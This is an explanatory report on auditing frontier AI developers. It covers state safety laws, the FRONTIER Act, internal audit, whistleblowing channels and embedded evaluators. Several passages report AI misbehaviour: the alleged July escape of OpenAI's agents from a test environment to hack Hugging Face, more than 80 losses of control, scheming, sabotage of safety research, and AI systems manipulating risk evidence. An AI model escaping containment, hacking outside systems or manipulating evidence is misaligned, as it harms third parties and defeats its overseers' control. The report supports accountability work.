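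On either description, the criteria include the company's own promises. All three state laws require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, implement it and comply with it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). If the developer with 40 internal deployments had promised prior approval in its Illinois framework, its late approval might have breached state law as well as company policy, and the auditor would have to decide whether any breach was material.

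This gives the audit some force, but it also gives developers a reason to make fewer commitments or to word them as options. If auditors take their work seriously, the first few audits could therefore make frameworks more cautious and less specific. A good auditor can counter this by listing the commitments that were too vague to test, to show readers how much of the framework the conclusion covers.

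Assessing internal controls is useful because a company can comply for a whole year by luck, and an auditor who looked only at compliance would miss this. If nothing in the company's launch system stops a team from deploying an unapproved model, a clean record may only mean that no team was rushed enough to skip approval.

Calling an assessment an "audit" doesn't establish how much confidence its result deserves. Accountants would normally expect an audit to provide reasonable assurance, the higher of their two levels, while a technical firm might use the word for a document review followed by interviews. Two developers could therefore publish reports under the same law that are based on very different amounts of work. Until regulators or common practice narrow the range, it makes sense to specify the level of assurance in both the contract and the report.

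The Act sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, screening for conflicts of interest and publishing the report. California's AB 1405 addresses a related problem through a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help buyers find an auditor and confirm the auditor's identity. How much more buyers can learn from it depends on what auditors must prove to join.

Illinois auditors will also have access to more information than the public. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must keep for five years any information it redacts from public documents, so an auditor can compare the full and public versions and check whether the redactions changed the meaning. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic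 risk and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

An adverse audit report doesn't by itself lead to a penalty. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general share oversight, but only the attorney general can enforce the Act, according to a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Customers can't sue under the Act over an adverse report.

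### California and New York rely on the developer's own reports

California's SB 53 was the model for the Illinois law, and New York's RAISE Act resembles both in scope and substance. All three address catastrophic risks, which include harms such as $1 billion in property damage. But in California and New York, officials and the public learn about a developer's compliance mostly from the developer.

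SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, but a dispute in February 2026 showed how hard such a rule can be to apply. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and its framework called for special safeguards on such models to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

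Nobody outside the company could easily settle this. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have established which safeguards were running on the release date, but would still have needed to know what the sentence required. OpenAI itself said the sentence could be read in more than one way, which made it a poor criterion. An auditor hired before the release could have asked the company to fix the wording first. After the release, any clarification from OpenAI would also have been a defence of its own conduct, so an auditor would have had to look for earlier evidence of what the company meant.

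### The FRONTIER Act would ask a harder question

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September the bill was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join other AI bills in a package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

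The Illinois auditor checks whether a company met its obligations. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the federal bill would require an independent organisation to determine that the company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. A company that fully complied with a weak framework could therefore pass the Illinois audit but fail the federal one.

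The bill doesn't prescribe how to reach that judgement. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, says the government would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licence of any whose work didn't hold up in practice. Fathom argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to set a testing method in law. This seems right, because any test Congress wrote in 2026 would probably be out of date before the first verifier used it.

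The drawback is that verifiers may interpret "adequate" differently. If developers can choose among them, a lenient verifier will attract business. The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, but because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier could work for years before one of its clients had a serious failure. The bill's requirement to report safety incidents may help, since a run of smaller incidents at one verifier's clients would give the government an earlier reason to investigate. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

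OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said at the September event Saxena covered that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. The effect on the states is more contentious. The draft that the bill came from would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the draft, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. If Congress passed such a provision before 2028, the Illinois audit might never begin.

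### An auditor or an evaluator

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 refers to an "independent external auditor or evaluator". It is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored it would face no statutory penalty. The "or" also gives signatories considerable latitude, because auditors and evaluators answer different questions.

An evaluator tests a model or a safeguard and reports how it performed, for example that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks with a given set of tools, or that a filter stopped most attacks. Results from skilled testers are much better evidence about danger than anything in the company's approval records. But an evaluator who sees only the model can't tell whether the company tested it on time, whether the right person approved the release, or whether the version customers received had the same protections.

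An auditor can conclude that the company followed its rules over a period, but usually can't say whether the rules were wise.

An evaluator and an auditor would have examined different questions in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. An evaluator could have tested whether the model deceived its users or sabotaged research tasks, and might have found nothing alarming. Those tests wouldn't have addressed the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had promised safeguards and not installed them. An auditor could have addressed that allegation, but readers would have learned nothing more about how the model behaved.

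One organisation can both evaluate a developer's models and audit its compliance with its own framework, if it has the staff and access. But the accord's wording would let a signatory choose only an evaluator. The company could then truthfully say that an independent outsider had examined its work, even though nobody had checked whether it followed its framework. Readers of any report produced under the accord should first check what the outsider examined. The same applies to external evaluations under the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. A developer shouldn't offer an external evaluation of a model as a substitute for an Illinois audit, or an Illinois audit as evidence of how a model behaves under attack.

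### Why developers keep two frameworks

Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI similarly separates its *Frontier Governance Framework* from its *Preparedness Framework*.

Companies have respectable reasons to keep a voluntary document separate from the framework the law requires. Once the law requires a company to comply with its framework, any sentence in it can lead to an enforcement action. A voluntary document can contain ambitious goals, untested ideas and advice to the rest of the industry, most of which a company would probably delete if it had to defend each line in court. The two documents may also differ in scope. The state laws focus on catastrophic risk as legislators define it, whereas a company sets its own capability thresholds and may want to change them as it learns more. Anthropic has revised its voluntary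 policy often in 2026, but Illinois requires a published justification for each material change to a legal framework.

The arrangement also lets a company put its most demanding promises in the document that no attorney general can readily enforce. Outsiders may not notice, because both documents describe thresholds and safeguards in similar language.

An audit of only one framework can miss many of a developer's other commitments and legal duties. An Illinois auditor would have no reason to test the promises in Anthropic's voluntary policy, such as its schedule for risk reports, unless the company had repeated them in its legal framework. A clean result from Anthropic's yearly outside check of the voluntary policy would not show whether the company had sent the state the required incident reports.

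If the developer with 40 deployments had promised prior approval only in its voluntary framework, its Illinois auditor could correctly issue a clean report in a year when one model went live three days before its approval. Many readers would wrongly assume that the report covered the voluntary promise.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. Before the work starts, the assessor can ask the developer for a list of every safety commitment it has made, with the source document and the dates each one applied. The assessor can then report which commitments it tested and which it left out. The list would also reveal contradictions, such as a threshold that is stricter in one document than in another.

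### California's case against OpenAI

A company's safety claims can end up in court even where no law requires an audit. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

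Some of the underlying facts come from OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company announced that its models had broken out of an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and later called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company counted these incidents itself, and they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

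The state's account of how this happened is disputed. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, after deliberately omitting or removing safeguards that it applies to its public models. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

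The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with public assurances that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in secure environments and constantly oversaw experiments. This allegation supports the first of the state's two claims, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. That claim also covers the agents' alleged unauthorised access to outside systems. The second claim, public nuisance, concerns the danger that the testing created for the public, and the state could in principle win on it without proving that anything OpenAI said was false.

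To prove that the assurances were misleading, the state will need much the same evidence as an auditor: the exact statements and their dates, the internal policies in force at the time, and records of what the monitoring caught and how staff responded. Some statements may be hard to test. METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or restrain those models through prompts, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). A company could therefore promise "constant oversight", use software to monitor every session, and still have no person notice an escape. Whether that would mislead the public depends on what people reasonably took the promise to mean.

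The allegations are also relevant to what an audit should cover, because they concern experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment, where the public-facing safeguards were allegedly absent. An auditor assigned to review only released products would have had no reason to look there.

OpenAI rejects California's portrayal. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

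The state describes that engagement very differently. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If a court agrees, the finding would matter to private assessors, who have no subpoena power and get only the access their contracts give them.

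California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted, say, each person who received a misleading statement as a violation. Even so, the orders to change its practices would probably matter more to the company.

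Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have brought a separate suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition statute as the state's suit. The Illinois and New York safety laws expressly bar private suits, but these groups are suing under a general business law that applies to any company in California. If either case ends in an order specifying how a developer must isolate and monitor its experiments, auditors could use that order as criteria. It would probably be more exact than most of the developers' own criteria.

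## Checks inside the company

An outside assessor works largely from records that the developer's staff created, and those staff also get the first chance to stop a bad decision. The assessor therefore needs to know who inside the company checks safety work, whom they answer to and what they can block.

### The three lines model

Many large companies organise their checks using the *three lines model* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association. Operating teams form the first line, because they take the risks and manage them day to day. Compliance and risk specialists form the second. They write rules, monitor the operating teams and challenge their decisions. *Internal audit*, the third line, checks whether everyone else's controls work. Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board.

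At the developer with 40 internal deployments, the research team that wants to use a new model owns the risk, and the safety officer who must approve the deployment oversees that team. An internal auditor, who approves nothing, would compare the approvals with the launch records and report the late approval and the missing one to the board. If she had helped design the approval system, she would be judging her own work.

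The safety officer normally answers to the chief executive, who may be keen to release the model. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, so managers can't dismiss that person on their own authority over a finding they dislike.

### Which bodies developers have

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for most of the oversight work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer implements the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, proposes changes to it, interprets its wording and receives reports of breaches. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone that senior can probably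 stop a research team more easily than a compliance manager could. But an officer who interprets the rules, applies them and hears complaints about how they were applied can't also provide independent assurance.

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the members of its board's safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the voting power on certain matters. The blogger thezvi concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them. If so, the Trust's authority depends partly on the people it oversees.

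The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns oversight to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. The group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the chief executive or his delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can also halt a release. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, so an assessor should confirm that these roles still exist.

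Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, a test result that gives early warning of a dangerous capability triggers a response plan, which internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council must approve. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company applies the framework. This review is close to an audit, but the council may be reviewing plans it approved itself.

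### How Anthropic approves a risk report

The latest confirmed version of Anthropic's policy is 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. The company promises to publish any new version by the day it takes effect, so an assessor can check its website for changes to the procedure.

Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments, but doesn't commit to doing so. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report along with the criticism, so they can see objections that the drafters didn't accept. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how the company should proceed with developing and deploying models. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Trust, with their decisions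 and the internal criticism.

The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. It needs their approval only when the argument for it relies heavily on the risk from competitors' models.

| Who | When they see the report | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | They write it | Advise, but not block |
| Internal critics | In draft | Object, with their comments going to the executives, board and Trust |
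| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | When it is ready for approval | Approve or refuse it, and change plans for the models |
| Board | Usually after approval | Refuse approval in the special case above; otherwise use its general power over management |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually after approval | Refuse approval in the special case above; otherwise request an external review or elect different directors |
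| At least 200 employees | In final, unredacted form | Raise concerns or report a breach |

The procedure doesn't cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Since both must approve the report, either could presumably block it, though the officer would then be opposing the head of the company.

By the time the executives see a risk report, customers may have been using a model for months, so a refusal would mean withdrawing the model or changing its safeguards. The officer approves individual deployments separately, and Anthropic's August risk report describes a review before internal deployment. An assessor needs the records of those earlier decisions to find out who could have stopped a particular model. In each risk report, Anthropic must also discuss whether the internal deployments it decided on between reports still seem reasonable.

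Management sometimes holds work back. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. A six-week delay is significant when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Even so, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

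### How a developer could set up internal audit

An internal audit function is different from the bodies described so far. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine the choices a developer would face in creating one. They draw on auditing standards and experience in other industries but haven't tested their proposals at an AI company, so their ratings of the options are informed judgements.

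The proposed reporting line for internal audit follows the profession's standards. A chief audit executive leads the function, reports directly to the board or its audit committee, and stays separate from the product and safety teams. Separation from the safety teams is necessary because they run many of the controls auditors will examine. A safety researcher who moves into audit would need a cooling-off period before checking controls she recently helped design. This will be awkward in practice because few people understand both frontier models and auditing.

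The board approves an audit plan, which could cover models, the systems around them and the company's governance of them. A model audit can check, for example, whether capability tests reflect what the model can do and whether classifiers stop harmful output. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they require scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards.

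System audits cover access controls, logging, monitoring, model weight security and incident response. Such an audit might have revealed that Anthropic's contractor platforms had no classifier logs. System audits can establish whether the company would notice and contain attacks on a model, but not how often those attacks succeed.

Governance audits examine who makes decisions, what information they have and whether they act on warnings. They are the cheapest of the three, and their findings stay valid longest. But a company can have well-run committees and still have controls that don't work. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which kept documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

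The paper finds that combining all three gives the most durable assurance but costs the most. For a developer that can't do all three at once, system audits seem the best place to start. IT and security auditors already have most of the skills needed, and outside evaluators already test many of the models.

### Who should do the auditing

A developer can employ its own internal auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or use *co-sourcing*, which means keeping a small team and bringing in specialists. Employees know the company's systems and can work inside its secure environment, but outsiders may find them less credible. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company must send it sensitive information, and the firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting or software. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit at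 first, then moved to co-sourcing, and had largely brought the work in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing under a chief audit executive who works for the developer. Internal auditors could keep the most sensitive material to themselves and ask the specialists to assess particular questions. This protects secrets but leaves the specialists with weaker evidence. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on its models' sabotage risk, it relied mostly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and inspected little of the underlying material. A specialist working that way can find a flaw in the reasoning but may not discover that an answer is false.

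Auditors also need different degrees of access for different questions. Policies and organisation charts are enough to show who is supposed to approve a deployment. To find out whether the approval system works, auditors need incident records, staff interviews and probably the system's logs. A developer can reduce the security risk by granting access in tiers, limiting how long it lasts, or having auditors read sensitive files in a controlled room.

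### How often to audit

The IIA requires auditors to reassess the risks their audit plan is based on at least once a year and recommends a quarterly review. Companies typically audit high-risk areas annually and low-risk ones every two or three years. Annual audits would be too infrequent for some work at AI developers. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so there might be three releases between annual audits.

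Annual audits may suit governance and stable systems. After a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capability, a developer could move to quarterly or half-yearly audits of selected areas. If a new risk falls outside the audit plan, auditors could do a rapid review that gives limited assurance in six to eight weeks. Each extra audit takes up the time of the staff being audited, including safety staff.

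Auditors can also use software to check records continuously. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Internal auditors could use the same logs, provided they also test the software that analyses them, for example by planting a fake breach to see whether the software detects it.

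### Which developers have internal auditors

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have internal audit functions, as large listed companies generally do. Public documents don't make clear whether those auditors test compliance with the companies' AI safety frameworks. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance in the industry covered such compliance.

Anthropic promises to review its implementation of its policy "regularly", but doesn't say who will do this, who they will report to or whether it will publish the results. This commitment doesn't amount to internal audit, even combined with the yearly outside review of its procedures. Its stock market listing won't necessarily change this, because the company plans to follow the rules of Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require an internal audit function.

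The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal auditors could do this work, but the Code allows other arrangements.

### How employees can report a breach

An employee who sees colleagues skip a required test may know about the breach months before an auditor arrives. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents of potentially harmful use, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

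That anonymous channel uses NAVEX, an outside reporting service, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Employees can also give their names, and they can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, correcting any breach it confirms and documenting what it found. The policy doesn't require an outside investigator.

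Every quarter the board receives an update on reports of possible breaches, including those the company couldn't substantiate. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly. It can choose whether to tell the public as well.

When a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, so that the officer is not the only person to see it. The board member may still need staff to investigate, so an assessor should also check who investigated the report and whether the officer had access to the file.

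Anthropic promises to protect anyone who makes a report from retaliation. It also promises that non-disparagement clauses, which restrict criticism of the company, won't stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help employees who aren't sure how to read a vague rule.

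The policy is narrow, though. AIWI found that it doesn't cover every breach of the law or other misconduct, and that Anthropic handles the rest under separate policies that weren't public at the time. An employee may therefore need to work out which company document contains a broken promise before knowing where to report it. AIWI also found that research partners and evaluation organisations could apparently use the channel, which is useful because an outside tester may notice a breach unrelated to the assigned test.

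A low number of reports is hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff follow the rules or that they don't trust the reporting channel. An assessor can learn more from how long the company took to investigate reports, what it corrected, and what happened to the careers of people who reported under their own names.

### What insiders do better and what they miss

Insiders can look at raw logs and unreleased models without negotiating a contract. They can intervene the same day and check a month later whether a fix has lasted. They also know about problems that wouldn't occur to an outsider. In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic found that its evaluations in one field weren't explicitly designed to establish the safety margin its policy called for, which an outside reader of the published results could easily have missed.

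The same review shows how much discretion a company has when it judges itself. Anthropic graded its own four shortfalls and changed or clarified its policy in response to three. Some of the changes were probably sensible, but no independent person had to agree with them.

Internal reviewers also depend on the company for their pay and promotion. Anthropic expected its share sale to value the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a reviewer who owns shares may lose a lot of money by delaying an important model. Reporting to the board reduces pressure from managers but doesn't remove this financial interest.

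Shared assumptions are harder to address, because an honest reviewer may not notice them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a recent example. METR had extensive non-public data and agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

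Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before telling investors this, Anthropic had written that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic's staff weren't necessarily wrong in August, but readers who had only the company's account would not have known that well-informed outsiders saw the evidence differently.

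Anthropic's August risk report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may catch errors that staff overlook, but it is a poor independent check on its own trustworthiness. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

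### When an outside assessor can rely on internal audit

The IAASB's general assurance standard allows a practitioner to use internal auditors' work after checking that their position in the company supports their objectivity, that they are competent, and that they work systematically, with quality control. The practitioner must also decide whether the specific work is adequate for the engagement and, as with an outside expert's work, is still responsible for the conclusion.

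The IAASB's separate rules for audits of financial statements are a useful guide to how much outside reviewers should rely on a company's internal checks. The more judgement a question involves, or the higher the risk of a material error, the more of the work the outside auditor must do directly. The auditor must also repeat some of the internal auditors' tests.

Suppose an internal auditor had already compared all 40 approvals with the launch dates. An outside assessor could repeat the comparison for ten deployments, including the two exceptions, and accept the rest if the results matched. She should check for herself that the list is complete. She would also have to make her own decision about whether to believe that the officer gave one approval orally, and whether the two exceptions were material.

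She couldn't treat a review by the safety officer the same way, however careful, because the officer made the decisions under review. She would have to treat it as evidence from management and test it. The same applies to work by the company's "internal auditors" if they report only to the chief executive, recently worked on the approval system, or can't produce the records behind their findings.

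## Appointing an outside assessor: independence, pay, access and publication

An outside assessor can build on a developer's internal checks only if her contract lets her see that work and report what she finds. The developer usually has more bargaining power because it owns the models and records and can often choose another assessor.

Until recently, most outside assessors tested models through external interfaces shortly before release. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that embedding allows deeper checks on risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges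 that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Each developer therefore has to negotiate these terms with its assessor.

### Competence

The skills an assessor needs depend on the claim being assessed. Anthropic's first embedded evaluators will come from the consulting company Accenture, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture calls Faculty a recognised expert in testing models for leading AI developers. Because Accenture owns Faculty, a reader would want to see some of Faculty's published evaluations.

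OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations in November: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, which examines model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. These are strong choices for technical questions, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An accounting or consulting firm could probably do that job well. A developer that wants both technical and compliance checks needs a mixed team or separate appointments.

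Skilled assessors can also have too little time. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. They had six days on site over three visits, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. Whoever commissions an assessment should therefore ask how many people will work on it and for how many days, as well as what they know.

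Developers may also want a say in which individuals the assessor sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Vetting people who will see unreleased models is reasonable, but a company could use an unexplained veto to keep out a persistent critic. A contract can reduce that risk by limiting refusals to stated grounds and letting the assessor publish how many people the company turned away.

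### Who pays

The money for an assessment can come from the developer, the assessor, a government, or a pool that many developers pay into.

For now, Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes the purpose as building capacity in independent evaluation, but Accenture's announcement refers more broadly to AI safety, so the figure doesn't show the evaluators' budget.

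Direct payment is faster because people who can evaluate frontier models are scarce and expensive, and developers have the money to hire them. A large firm is also less dependent on any one client. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's services, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. But the managers who run the evaluation team may depend on the contract much more than Accenture's shareholders do. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and Anthropic's goodwill may be worth more to that business than the evaluation fees. The partnership isn't exclusive, which helps a little because Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

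METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations. In September it was discussing a pilot with Anthropic that it would fund itself. Transluce and its staff aren't taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. Readers don't have to wonder whether such an assessor softened a finding to protect its fee. But relying on donations limits how many developers a nonprofit can examine and how long it can stay. The nonprofit also still needs the developer's permission to return, and access to unreleased models is valuable to a research group even without payment.

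OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Accountants have a similar rule against contingent fees in assurance work. The rule is necessary but gives weak protection, because a developer can pay an assessor in full for a harsh report and then never hire that assessor again.

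Anthropic says that in the long run it wants assessors to be paid from pooled or state funds. Congress set up a similar arrangement in accounting in 2002, when it created a body to inspect audit firms and made listed companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so that no company could withhold its share over an unwelcome inspection. A pool for AI evaluators would need rules on who distributes the money. If developers ran it together, no single developer would have power over assessors, but developers as a group still would. State-funded assessors would depend on a government that may have its own reasons to want a developer to look safe or unsafe.

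### Ties other than the fee

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi recounts, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire could still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with its client. It is also partly an adviser, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This work is useful, but it is closer to an advisory review than to an independent check.

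Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI raises a milder concern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several joint projects, including one that stress-tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming. This gives Apollo's staff a head start in understanding OpenAI's systems. But if the new assessment covers methods that Apollo helped develop, Apollo would be reviewing its own work.

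Individual assessors may also hope to work for the developer one day. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions that developers worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. A waiting period before an assessor joins any frontier developer would address that worry and make the assessor's report more credible.

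### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from Indian factories. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants in the state had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant hired its own auditor.

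The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest in the old one. Plants in the new system no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

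Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), while the repeated measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

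The experiment simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how their results were checked, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A developer that paid its assessor's fee into a pool but didn't let anyone repeat the assessor's tests might get much less of the benefit.

The findings carry over best to AI claims that a second assessor can check in the same way, such as dated approvals or the share of harmful requests that a classifier blocks. No instrument can measure whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is low, so there would be no measurement on which to base a bonus for accuracy.

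Random assignment is also harder when few organisations are qualified. A pollution auditor can measure most chimneys in much the same way, whereas an embedded team may need weeks to learn a developer's systems, and the developer would have to clear people from every organisation in the draw. The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants that broke the limits, which gave them a reason to clean up once the audits became honest, but a voluntary accord has no such power.

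There is also no evidence that AI assessors falsify results as the Gujarat auditors did. But the experiment shows the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, and developers could address that risk now without a new law. A board committee, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust in Anthropic's case, could take over the choice of assessor from management. The parties could fix the fee and the length of the appointment in advance, and pay a second assessor to repeat a sample of the tests.

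### How much the assessor can see

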